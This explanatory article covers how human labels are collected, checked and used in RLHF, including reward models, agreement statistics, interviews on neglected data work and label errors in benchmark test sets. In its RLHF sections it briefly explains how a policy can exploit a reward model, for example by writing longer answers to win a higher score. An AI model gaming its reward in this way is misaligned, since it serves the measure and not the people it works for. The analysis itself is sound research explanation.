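# Why good human labels are hard to get: neglected data work and its effect on RLHF

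## How human labels are made, checked and used in training

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program fits a rule to examples that already carry an answer. For instance, a program can learn to classify new online comments from a hundred thousand that are each marked as abusive or harmless. Many projects pay people, called annotators, to mark the examples. Each judgment an annotator records is a label, and the written instructions for making it are the guidelines. A label can be a class ("abusive"), a score, or a choice between two answers.

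Choices between answers became important with chatbots. Developers train the language models behind systems such as ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare answers that a model has written, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the sort of answer they picked. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and for mathematics and code a program can often check the answer instead. No such check exists for tone, clarity and helpfulness, so the quality of the comparisons limits the quality of the training signal.

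Data work means defining, collecting, labelling, checking, documenting and repairing data, as opposed to building models. In *Thinking about High-Quality Human Data*, the AI researcher Lilian Weng (2024) acknowledges that machine-learning techniques can improve data quality, but thinks that collecting human data depends mainly on attention to detail and careful execution. Both matter because people have to make decisions about a single item at many points in a project.

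### One comment, ten annotators

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) wanted to measure personal attacks across 63 million comments from English Wikipedia discussion pages, far more than anyone could pay people to read. They had annotators label whether each of about 116,000 comments contained a personal attack, then trained a classifier on those labels to label the rest.

The researchers first had to define the task. Wikipedia forbids personal attacks, but the rule alone does not settle whether an insult aimed at a third party counts, or a comment that only quotes an insult, so the form had separate boxes for these. The researchers tested several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which annotators agreed most. This is sensible but slightly risky, because the question that is easiest to agree on may not be quite the one they wanted to ask.

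Fewer than 1% of the comments in a random sample were attacks, too few for a classifier to learn much from. The researchers therefore added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others. About 17% of these were attacks.

They recruited annotators through Crowdflower, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each annotator first took a ten-question test, with on average half attacks and half harmless comments, and anyone who scored below 70% was excluded. The test removed only about the worst 2%. It can't have been very strict, because someone who answers ten balanced yes-or-no questions at random gets seven or more right about one time in six. The stronger safeguard was that the platform kept mixing test questions into the real work, at a rate of 10%. Questions like these, whose answers are already known, are called gold items, and they catch annotators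 who pass the test and then stop reading.

At least ten annotators labelled each comment. The researchers threw out labels from people who ticked both "attack" and "not an attack" for the same comment, and dropped comments that most annotators flagged as not English. They labelled each remaining comment by majority vote, so a comment with seven votes for "attack" and three against was labelled an attack.

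*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) describes a fuller, iterative procedure drawn from textbooks and published projects. The project's managers first label a small pilot batch themselves, preferably of difficult cases, and rewrite the guidelines wherever they have trouble applying them. They then train the annotators and give them a first batch. Someone reviews that batch by comparing annotators with one another, scoring gold items or reading a sample. If the work falls short, the managers retrain the annotators, revise the guidelines or send the batch back. They combine the labels into one per item only when the batch is good enough. An expert can settle each conflict by hand, but this is slow. Majority voting is cheaper, but it assumes that all annotators are equally reliable and make mistakes at random, so some projects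 instead weight each annotator by an estimate of reliability.

Few published projects describe the whole process. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Among those that used manual annotation, 22% mentioned a pilot, 18% mentioned training the annotators and 9% mentioned gold items. Where several labels needed combining, 46% of the papers did not make clear how the team had done it. Klie and colleagues judged the quality management of 30% of the works subpar. A single person coded the papers, and the counts cover only what the papers report, so actual practice is probably somewhat better, though readers often can't tell whether that is true of a particular dataset.

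### A preference between two answers

A preference label records which of two model answers to the same prompt an annotator chose. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such labels for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. One of the paper's illustrative prompts asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. For a prompt like this, the model writes several stories and an annotator ranks them.

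OpenAI prepared its annotators for ranking much as other labeling projects do. It screened them with a test, trained them on the project, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. But ranking calls for a different kind of judgment. Annotators have to guess what the prompt's writer wanted, and OpenAI told them to skip a prompt when the task was very unclear. A request for a story about a bear also has no single correct answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown; all the answers to a prompt may be right, or all may be wrong. This limits the use of gold items, which check annotators against answers known in advance. A project can plant a pair in which one story is gibberish to catch annotators who are not reading, but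 it can hardly plant the close calls where judgment matters.

OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Each ranking was then split into pairs, with four answers giving six pairs and nine giving 36. The pairs from one ranking aren't independent, because they all depend on one person's reading of one prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, their model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they had to process the pairs from each prompt as a group.

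Other projects show annotators two answers and ask how strongly they prefer one over the other. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. In the eight-point case, as in other work, the developers reduced each rating to "A" or "B" before training, so weak and strong preferences counted the same.

### The three stages of RLHF

The first stage trains a pretrained language model to answer prompts. Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and developers train the model to imitate those answers.

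In the second stage the preference labels come in, from about 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's case. Developers take the model from the first stage, remove its last layer and put in its place one that outputs a single number. The result is a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. What connects scores to choices is a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

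If two answers have equal scores, the chance that an annotator picks A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change these chances.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it tries to reduce the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model already scores the better answer two points higher and the annotator chose that answer, the loss is 0.13 and the scores barely move. If the annotator chose the worse answer by mistake, the loss is 2.13, and the scores are pushed about seven times as hard in the wrong direction. Several groups have deliberately flipped labels to test how many such errors a reward model can tolerate.

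The third stage needs no annotators. The language model being trained, now called the policy, writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this stage. The score only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized too hard for it produces high-scoring answers that read badly, so OpenAI also subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the policy drifted from the first-stage model.

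Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, comparing both probabilities with those from a fixed copy of the starting model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and uses the same kind of labels, including mistaken ones.

### Agreement, kappa and accuracy

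The usual way to check labels without an answer key is to have two people label the same items and measure their agreement, which is the share of items they label the same way. Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators behind InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and considered this quite high for such a complex task.

Some of that is luck. Two people who toss coins over pairs of answers agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

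kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 when labelers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. If labelers choose between two options and both come up equally often, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. Agreement of 73% then gives a score of (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46, and agreement of 63% gives 0.26.

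Correcting for chance agreement lowers the score more when one label is rare. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) includes a small check in which two people looked for personal attacks in 100 comments and agreed on 96, but kappa was only 0.69. From these figures, chance agreement works out to about 87%, which is what two people would reach if each randomly marked about 7% of comments as attacks.

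On one popular scale, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate" agreement. The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff uses alpha, a close relative of kappa, and treats anything under 0.667 as unreliable. The labels on the Wikipedia comments, with an alpha of 0.45, fall well below that. Klie and colleagues point out that all such boundaries are arbitrary.

A more useful exercise is to ask what a given level of agreement implies about accuracy. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that both annotators are right with the same probability a, and that they err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

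agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 73% then implies that each annotator is right about 84% of the time, so about one label in six is wrong. Agreement of 63% implies that each is right about 76% of the time. (In the balanced case this reduces to a = (1 + √kappa) / 2, where a is each annotator's accuracy.)

Each of the assumptions often fails. Annotators differ in skill, and one who is right 95% of the time paired with one who is right 76% of the time also produces 73% agreement. The equation also has a second solution, in which both annotators are right only 16% of the time, as could happen if both read the scale upside down. Independence is the weakest assumption, because a pair of answers that misleads one annotator tends to mislead others. Two annotators who always choose the longer answer agree on every pair and have a kappa of 1, but their accuracy is only the share of pairs in which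 the longer answer is better. For the bear stories, the assumption that there is a right answer was already doubtful.

High agreement shows only that a labeling process is repeatable, which Klie and colleagues consider necessary but not sufficient for good labels. They recommend that somebody also read a sample of the labels. They add that low agreement doesn't always mean the labels are bad, since some questions are subjective.

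### Random error, directional error and disagreement

Two annotators can part ways, or be wrong together, for reasons that call for quite different repairs.

Random errors are mistakes whose direction doesn't depend on the content of the answers, as when an annotator near the end of a shift means to click the left-hand answer but clicks the right-hand one. Collecting more labels corrects for them. If three annotators are each right 84% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 93% of the time. Random errors shrink the gap between the scores a reward model gives good and bad answers, but with enough labels, and fewer than half of them wrong, the good answer still scores higher.

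Suppose that annotators short of time tend to choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough. This is directional error, in which the wrong labels lean one way. Collecting more labels does not help, because the majority vote of ten annotators with this habit favours the longer answer more consistently than one annotator does. Training then makes the problem worse, because a policy can raise its score just by writing more. Lambert lists several such biases in preference data, including preferences for length, for certain formatting and for answers that flatter the user. He considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct than flattery, which annotation guidelines usually don't cover.

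The Wikipedia comment with seven votes for "attack" and three against may involve no error. All ten annotators may have read it carefully, but some people count heavy sarcasm as an attack and others do not. This is disagreement, where careful annotators give different labels because they read the criterion differently or hold different values. A majority vote discards it, but Wulczyn and colleagues tried keeping it by training their classifiers on the share of votes for "attack" (0.7) as well as on the majority label (1). Their best classifier tracked the share of annotators who saw an attack better when trained on shares, with a rank correlation of 0.68 against 0.59 when trained on majority labels. Surprisingly, it also predicted the majority label slightly better.

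Many filters for bad annotators flag people whose labels differ from everyone else's, so they risk removing careful annotators who disagree along with careless ones. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), a study of spam filtering, concludes that the filtering distorts the distribution of labels. Preference training can also obscure the nature of a disagreement. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each answer a single score for all annotators, so a 60–40 split in favour of answer A becomes a gap of about 0.4 points, whether every annotator slightly preferred A or 60% strongly liked it and the rest strongly disliked it.

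## Google's interviews on neglected data work

Few published projects report using pilots, annotator training or gold items, though none of these is new or especially hard to set up. In 2020, researchers at Google asked people who build AI systems how they handled their data and what happened when something was wrong with it.

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). The interviews took place by video between May and July 2020 and lasted about 75 minutes each. Twenty-three practitioners were in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 were in the US, and 14 were in East and West African countries, including ten in Nigeria. About two-thirds were AI engineers or start-up founders. All worked on what the researchers call high-stakes AI, systems whose mistakes can affect the safety or well-being of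 people or animals. Their projects included cancer diagnosis, crop disease, loans, landslides and poaching.

The study's central term is the data cascade, a chain of events in which a data problem compounds and causes damage later in the project. A cascade also leaves "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that take extra work to fix later. Of the 53 practitioners, 92% described at least one cascade and 45.3% described two or more.

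### Four triggers

The most common trigger, reported by 54.7% of the practitioners, was changing conditions in the physical world. Teams collect clean training data under controlled conditions, but the deployed system relies on cameras and sensors that age, move or gather dust. Two practitioners working on road safety in India explained that bad weather can shift a roadside camera slightly, and the model may then miss traffic violations. These cascades took the longest to surface, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after deployment. A few teams had started deliberately adding blurred or damaged images to the training data so that the model could handle them.

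Missing domain expertise came next, at 43.4%. Engineers had to decide which labels were correct, or which records to throw away, in fields they didn't know well. One practitioner in India trained models on insurers' past decisions to accept or reject claims, and estimated that 10–15% of those decisions were wrong. Nobody could go back and correct them. The practitioner added that two people can disagree about whether the insurer should pay the same claim. Of the cases in the study, this is the closest to preference labeling, because the labels are people's judgments and mix error with disagreement.

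About a third of interviewees (32.1%) described conflicting rewards. Nurses, farmers and wildlife patrollers often had to collect data on top of their existing jobs, and gained little by doing it well. The founder of an Indian health start-up recalled a community health worker who collected good data at first but lost interest because the salary was 3,000 rupees a month either way. Paying more didn't reliably solve the problem, and in a few projects high payments led people to collect too many samples, which skewed the data. One medical researcher found that field staff gave more attention to data quality when they could see live indicators of it.

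The last trigger was poor documentation, at 20.8%. An American robotics team lost four months of medical data because some of the descriptive information was missing and collaborators had changed the format without understanding the context. By contrast, a team studying marine life in a Nordic ocean recorded even the time of a lunch break in its field notes. That note later let the team diagnose a fault in the data and save a large part of the dataset.

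The mix of triggers varied by region. In numbers of people, the reports divided as follows (one person could report several kinds):

| What set off the cascade | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world | 29 | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Missing domain expertise | 23 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Conflicting rewards | 17 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Poor documentation | 11 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

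The groups are so small that one person moves a percentage by four to seven points, but the gap in conflicting rewards is still large. This is probably because the American teams mostly built on existing data, such as satellite images and public datasets, while most of the Indian and African teams collected theirs from scratch through local partners. A company that hires annotators to compare chatbot answers also creates data from scratch, so in this respect it may have more in common with the Indian and African teams.

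### How a poaching model went wrong

In a wildlife project in India, a cascade stayed hidden until after the model was deployed. The team had trained the model to predict where poachers were likely to strike, but patrollers said the predicted locations were wrong. The team then worked more closely with them and learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. Because there were too few patrollers to cover everything, sending them to the wrong places would leave other places open to poachers.

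The usual way of testing a model would not have caught this. A team sets aside part of its data, trains the model on the rest, and counts how often the model is right on the part it set aside. Both parts come from the same records, so attacks missing from the training data are missing from the test too. Suppose poachers attack 100 times a year but the records contain only 30 attacks, all near roads. If the team trains on 24 and tests on six, a model that predicts attacks near roads can get all six right and score 100%, although it would miss the other 70.

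Sambasivan and colleagues describe this as the difference between goodness of fit and goodness of data. Accuracy measures how well a model fits the records a team has, but no comparable standard measure exists for how well those records represent poaching. Wildlife practitioners told the researchers they had realized only afterwards that they also needed to record details such as where the water sources were, whether land was farm or forest, and whether a person was a villager, a wildlife professional or a poacher.

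A reward model has the same weakness if its developers test it only on preference labels they held back from training. Those labels also reflect any habit of the annotators, such as favouring longer answers, so a reward model that has learned the habit will score better because of it.

### Why teams neglect data anyway

Sambasivan and colleagues concluded that teams could have avoided most cascades. The teams with the fewest cascades worked closely with domain experts, kept clear documentation, monitored incoming data and ran their models often enough to notice problems early. But the paper gives no numbers for this comparison, and these teams may just have had more time and money. The researchers acknowledge that avoiding cascades depends partly on time, money and access to experts.

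Career incentives are probably the main reason teams don't behave this way more often. A new model can bring publications and citations, which help people get jobs and places in research residencies. Improvements to data are harder to track and therefore to reward. The paper takes its title from a remark by an Indian practitioner who worked on healthcare.

University courses do little to prepare students for data work. They tend to provide small public datasets with clean values, so students practise choosing and fitting models but not creating the data. The computer-science curricula the interviewees described left out how to design a labelling task, train annotators and document a dataset. Yet 74% of the interviewees had gone on to collect data from scratch. Many admitted they weren't prepared, and some had abandoned projects as a result.

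Clients and funders were another obstacle. They would pay for a model, but practitioners struggled to persuade them to pay for good data collection and annotation, especially in India and the African countries. Clients expected high performance without asking much about how it was achieved, and some practitioners responded by tuning their models to look good in demonstrations.

Delay strengthens all of these incentives. If a fault takes two years to appear, the team will already have demonstrated the system, published the work and perhaps earned promotions. A team that skimps on data saves money now and may never have to deal with the consequences, particularly if someone else maintains the system by then.

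Some hurried teams may still have been right. A start-up that will run out of money in six months may do well to build a rough model first and fix the data later if anybody wants the product. The interviews don't show how often this was true, because the researchers didn't measure what better data would have cost or saved.

### How much weight the 92% can bear

The 92% figure is easy to over-interpret, mainly because the definition of a cascade is broad enough to cover both a few weeks of wasted effort and a patient who goes blind after a missed diagnosis. Most people who have worked in AI for four or five years, as the average interviewee had, could probably recall a data problem that caused trouble later. The researchers did not collect a comparable figure for bad code or badly chosen models, so nobody can tell from the study whether data is an unusually common source of trouble.

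The definition also includes problems that have little to do with neglect, such as wind moving a camera. A team can be blamed for failing to check its cameras, but the paper's largest category, which includes such problems, is still the one least connected to its main argument. The categories for expertise, rewards and documentation support that argument better, but each covers fewer than half of the interviewees.

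The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, mailing lists and personal contacts. They used purposive sampling, which means choosing people because they fit the topic, and snowball sampling, in which participants suggest further participants. Both are reasonable ways to find people with relevant experience, but the resulting sample can't be used to estimate how common cascades are in the industry. People who had experienced problems with bad data may also have been more willing to give a 75-minute interview.

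The percentages are shares of interviewees, not projects. The paper quotes some interviewees in groups of two or three, and at least two of them describe the same expedition, so one project could be counted more than once. The interviewees described their own work from memory, and the pandemic prevented the researchers from observing it in person.

The percentages also depend on the researchers' own labels. Two of them read the transcripts independently and developed categories, which the group refined through discussion. They did not calculate how well the two readers agreed, because they considered the codes a step in the analysis rather than its result. That is a reasonable position in qualitative research, but it is harder to defend when the paper reports results to a tenth of a percentage point, because readers can't tell whether another team would have counted the same stories as cascades.

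None of this undermines the individual accounts, which are specific and believable. The study is good evidence that these things happen and of how they happen, but weak evidence of how often.

The paper is even less directly relevant to RLHF. Only five of the 53 practitioners worked mainly on natural language processing (NLP), and none of the paper's cases involves RLHF. Sambasivan and colleagues believe that similar problems may exist throughout AI development, but they don't present this as a finding.

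Some of these mechanisms could carry over to RLHF. An annotator who compares two answers about tax law without knowing any tax law lacks domain expertise. One who earns the same for a careful comparison as for a quick one has the same reason as the health worker to stop taking care. If nobody records which version of the guidelines applied to which labels, later users of the data won't know what "better" meant when the annotator chose. Shifting cameras have no close equivalent, although users' requests change over time and may come to differ from the prompts annotators saw.

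There are also reasons to expect less neglect at large AI developers. They have more money than most of the start-ups in the study, and they can train and test a new model without waiting years for the results. OpenAI, for example, prepared its InstructGPT annotators with some care. Finding out whether neglect has damaged preference data therefore requires studying that data directly.

### What researchers and companies disclose

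The interviews are more than six years old, and nobody appears to have repeated them. There is newer evidence on the related question of how much people disclose about their annotation.

For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,603 papers published at the main NLP venues between 2018 and 2025. They had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each paper and fill in a form with 26 categories, such as who the annotators were and whether they had been trained. This produced records of 2,667 annotation tasks, since one paper can contain several.

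Authors usually disclosed where the annotators came from (90.4% of tasks) and how many items they had labelled (86.0%). They much less often gave information that would help a reader judge the labels, releasing adequate guidelines for 34.1% of tasks and mentioning training the annotators for 18.7%, almost exactly the share that Klie and colleagues found in dataset papers.

Reporting improved between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, though. The share of tasks with released guidelines rose from 20% to 40%, and the share with any mention of training rose from 13% to 21%. The share for which authors said whether annotators were paid rose from about 38% to 63%. The share with a named measure of agreement rose from roughly 34% to 42%; some of the others had only one annotator, so there was no agreement to measure. But mentions of filtering out bad labels or annotators fell from 28% to 24%.

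In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs these venues, introduced a checklist that asks authors to reflect on their data, annotation and ethics. To see whether it had helped, Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of relevant details that the authors had disclosed. The average score had been climbing since 2018. It rose modestly in 2022, then more slowly than before. They suggest that the checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading. It's hard to say more with only four years on either side, and we don't know what authors would have done without the checklist.

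The improvement is also uneven. Authors disclosed considerably more when people labelled text to build a dataset than when people judged a model's output, where they were more likely to leave out recruitment, pay, training and quality control. Judging outputs most resembles the preference labelling used in RLHF, and there is now much more of it in the sample, with 1,043 such tasks in the later period against 380 in the earlier one.

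These results also come from labels that are only moderately reliable. On a test set of 41 papers, Kunilovskaya and colleagues measured an average alpha of 0.585 between pairs of human readers and 0.606 between the model and the final human answers. Both are below the 0.667 that Krippendorff treats as a minimum. The model did better on pay (0.68) than on whether the guidelines were available (0.43), so the increase in information about pay is the more trustworthy of the two. Errors alone would produce an increase only if the model made different mistakes on older and newer papers, but they could change the size of a real increase. As with Klie and colleagues' counts, better reporting does not necessarily mean better annotation.

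Other signs suggest that data work has gained some standing. In *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (2021), a post on Google's research blog, Sambasivan urged conferences to welcome research on data and employers to reward staff for collecting, labelling and maintaining it. She said the interview study had already led to new advice in a Google guidebook for developers and designers. The same year, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, opened a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks.

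The new track solves part of the problem by giving people who build datasets somewhere to publish. But it is still a separate track, and one problem reported in the interview study was that conferences relegated datasets to tracks outside the mainstream. Hiring committees may still value a paper on a new model more highly.

AI companies have been disclosing less, even as academic authors have been disclosing more. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, read the public documentation for six families of language models from five companies and tried to answer ten questions about each, including how the company had chosen and prepared its annotators, how many preference labels it had collected and whether it had filtered them. Three of the families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama) had detailed documentation at first, but the detail declined sharply or disappeared in later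 versions.

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper gave the number of annotators, their ages and education, and how the company screened them, and it linked to the guidelines. Chalkidis found no further information on how OpenAI hired or prepared annotators for GPT-4 and later models. Google's documentation for its Gemma models mentions that the company collected preference pairs from human raters, but he found nothing there on the number of pairs, who the raters were or whether anyone filtered their choices.

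This is a working paper by one person, who graded the documents himself, and it covers models only up to GPT-5 in August 2025. It can't show whether companies became less careful, since a company may do excellent work in private. Chalkidis observes that the companies treat preference data as valuable private property, which is almost the opposite of undervaluing it. He thinks the decline has more to do with a shift of attention towards reasoning and other new abilities, and with the growing use of model-generated training data.

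A company can value its preference data highly and still give little time or credit to the people who produce it. It has become difficult for outsiders to tell whether this is happening, and the strongest evidence about label errors comes from datasets whose labels anyone can inspect.

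## Wrong labels in benchmark test sets

A benchmark is a test set that researchers share so they can compare models on the same items. If an item's label is wrong, a model loses a point for answering correctly and gains one for repeating the mistake.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels in ten popular image, text and audio datasets. Together these hold about 60 million items, too many to check by hand, so the researchers used a program to pick out suspicious labels and then paid people to review them.

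### Finding suspicious labels with a model

The program used confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang designed for datasets with only one label per item (*Confident Learning*, 2019). The method uses the labels and a model's estimate of each class's probability for each item. The model must not have trained on that item, because it may have memorized the label. The usual solution is to split the data into parts (four in their experiments), train on all but one, make predictions for the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once.

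Suppose eight photographs each carry the label "dog" or "fox", and a model gives these probabilities:

| Image | Label | P(dog) | P(fox) | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 0.96 | 0.04 | dog |
| 2 | dog | 0.92 | 0.08 | dog |
| 3 | dog | 0.88 | 0.12 | dog |
| 4 | dog | 0.64 | 0.36 | – |
| 5 | fox | 0.20 | 0.80 | fox |
| 6 | fox | 0.30 | 0.70 | fox |
| 7 | fox | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| 8 | fox | 0.90 | 0.10 | dog |

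The first step is to set a threshold for each class, equal to the model's average predicted probability for that class over the items with that label. The four images labeled "dog" give a threshold of 0.85, and the four labeled "fox" give a threshold of only 0.50.

An image then counts towards a class only if its probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If it reaches two thresholds, it counts towards the class with the higher probability. Image 8 is labelled "fox", but its 0.90 probability for dog reaches the dog threshold, so it counts as a probable dog. A cruder method that used only the model's top choice would also flag image 7, but image 7 is left out of the count here because its 0.60 for dog is well below what the model usually gives dogs.

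The third step turns the counts into an error rate. Three "fox" images cleared a threshold and one of them looked like a dog, so the program estimates that a third of the four "fox" labels, or about 1.3, are wrong. No "dog" label looks wrong, so the estimated error rate for all eight images is about 17%. Finally, the program ranks the images by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label, and takes roughly as many from the bottom as it estimates are mislabeled. Image 8 ranks lowest, at −0.80, so a person checks it.

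Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that, under certain conditions, confident learning can find every wrong label without flagging any correct ones, even if the model's predicted probabilities are somewhat off. One condition is that errors depend only on the true class, so that a dog is as likely to be labeled "fox" in a sharp photograph as in a blurred one. Real annotators surely make more mistakes on blurred photographs, so the output is best read as a list of possible errors.

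### Error rates in ten test sets

Northcutt and colleagues sent the candidates to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Five workers saw each item beside clear examples of its labeled class and the class the model predicted. They could choose the given label, the predicted one, both or neither. The researchers counted the given label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose it alone. For the two largest collections, workers checked a random sample and the researchers extrapolated from it.

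| Test set | Items | Candidates | Checked | Confirmed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 classes) | 10,000 | 275 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos, 100 classes) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photos) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (photos, 1,000 classes) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
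| QuickDraw (doodles) | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews (products) | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 307 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The error rates average 3.3%, with each test set weighted equally. Workers confirmed an average of about half of the candidate errors, with rates from 15% for MNIST to 90% for AudioSet.

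"Error" covers several kinds of problem here. Of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet, a majority of workers agreed on a replacement label for only 1,428. In another 597 cases they saw both classes in the photograph, in 293 they saw neither, and in 598 no answer won a majority. ImageNet allows only one label per photograph, so when a photograph shows two classes, the problem is that rule. In the film reviews, 552 of the 725 errors had no majority. The original labels there come from the reviewers' own star ratings, so many of these are probably reviews whose verdict is hard for a reader to guess.

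Northcutt and colleagues also checked how many errors confident learning had missed. Experts examined 934 ImageNet photographs that it had flagged and 1,000 that it had not. At least two experts reviewed each photograph, and they resolved their disagreements (23% of cases) together. They spent 67 seconds on each photograph, while the workers had spent five. They found errors in 41% of the flagged photographs and 16% of the others. From these results, the researchers estimated ImageNet's true error rate at nearly 20% instead of 6%. That estimate needs some caution, because in more than half of the newly found errors both labels fitted the photograph.

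The experts also chose "neither" more often than the workers had on the same flagged photographs (10.6% against 6.4%), and the model's suggestion less often. Workers who see two options and clear examples of each may settle for the better one, even when both are wrong.

### When corrections change the ranking

Most users of a benchmark care less about exact scores than about which model comes first. Correcting the labels left the ranking of 34 pretrained models largely unchanged over the full ImageNet test set. But the ranking nearly reversed on the 1,428 photographs with a clear replacement label. NASNet, a large model, came first under the original labels and 29th under the corrected ones. ResNet-18, one of the smallest, went from last to first.

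This reversal is partly arithmetic, since a prediction cannot match both the wrong label and its replacement. But that does not explain why the larger models matched the wrong labels more often, even though none of them had trained on these photographs. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models learn the annotators' habitual mistakes more closely from the training data, or that researchers have chosen newer designs partly for their scores on this test set. They leave the choice between these explanations to future work.

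The way the photographs were chosen may also have exaggerated the reversal. A photograph became a candidate only if a ResNet-50's prediction differed from its original label, so wrong labels that the model reproduced were missed. The replacement label was the one this model suggested. The 1,428 photographs therefore favour models that classify images as ResNet-50 does, which probably include its smaller relative ResNet-18.

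To simulate noisier test sets, the researchers removed correctly labelled photographs at random, which raised the share of originally mislabelled ones. They scored the models against the corrected labels throughout. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when the originally mislabelled share rose from 2.9% to 9%. On CIFAR-10, the smaller of two related models overtook the larger after an increase of about five percentage points. In both cases, a team relying on the uncorrected labels would have picked the wrong model.

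Whether wrong test labels can reverse a ranking depends on whether the errors are random or directional. Take a test with two possible answers, where random errors have flipped a share e of the labels. A model that is really right with probability a will score

measured accuracy = e + a(1 − 2e)

If 16% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 70.4% and one that is right 75% of the time scores 67%. A perfect model would score 84%. The gaps shrink, so it takes more test items to tell the models apart, but the better model still scores higher on average.

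Suppose the same 16% of labels all wrongly favour the longer answer. One model ignores length and judges 90% of all pairs correctly. A second model also judges 90% of the correctly labelled pairs correctly, but it has learned to favour length and gets only 30% of the mislabelled pairs right. Its true accuracy is therefore 80%, compared with 90% for the first model, yet it scores 87% on the test and the first model scores 77%. Tests of reward models on held-out preference labels can rank models wrongly in this way, and researchers have found errors in the test split of Anthropic's preference data.

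### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Confident learning does not account for some annotators being more reliable than others. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, describes the classic way to weight annotators by reliability when several people have labelled each item.

Suppose that one annotator, who is right 90% of the time, labels an item A. Two others, each right 60% of the time, label it B. A majority vote gives B. But if the three make their mistakes independently, the chances of seeing these labels are:

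- if the answer is A: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
- if the answer is B: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

If A and B were equally likely to begin with, the odds are therefore 4 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of 80%. If only one item in five is an A, the odds drop to even.

In practice nobody knows the 90% and 60% in advance. The procedure starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and scores each annotator against it. It then uses those scores to recalculate how probable each answer is for every item, scores the annotators again, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene gave each annotator a separate error rate for each true class, so the method can account for someone who often mistakes harmless comments for attacks but rarely does the reverse.

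This can work without an answer key because reliable annotators tend to agree with the others more often than unreliable ones do. In the example, the good annotator agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, while those two agree with each other on only 52%. If the classes are balanced and the errors are independent, the only better-than-chance accuracies that fit these three figures are 90%, 60% and 60%. But with a hundred shared items, chance could easily hide a gap this small.

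### When annotators share a mistake

Both methods can fail badly if the errors aren't independent. Suppose the two weaker annotators always pick the longer answer, which is better in 60% of pairs. They are still right 60% of the time and still agree with the good annotator on 58% of items, but they now agree with each other on every item. The accuracies that best fit this pattern are 100% for the two weaker annotators and 58% for the good one. Dawid and Skene's method would then label the longer answer as better every time.

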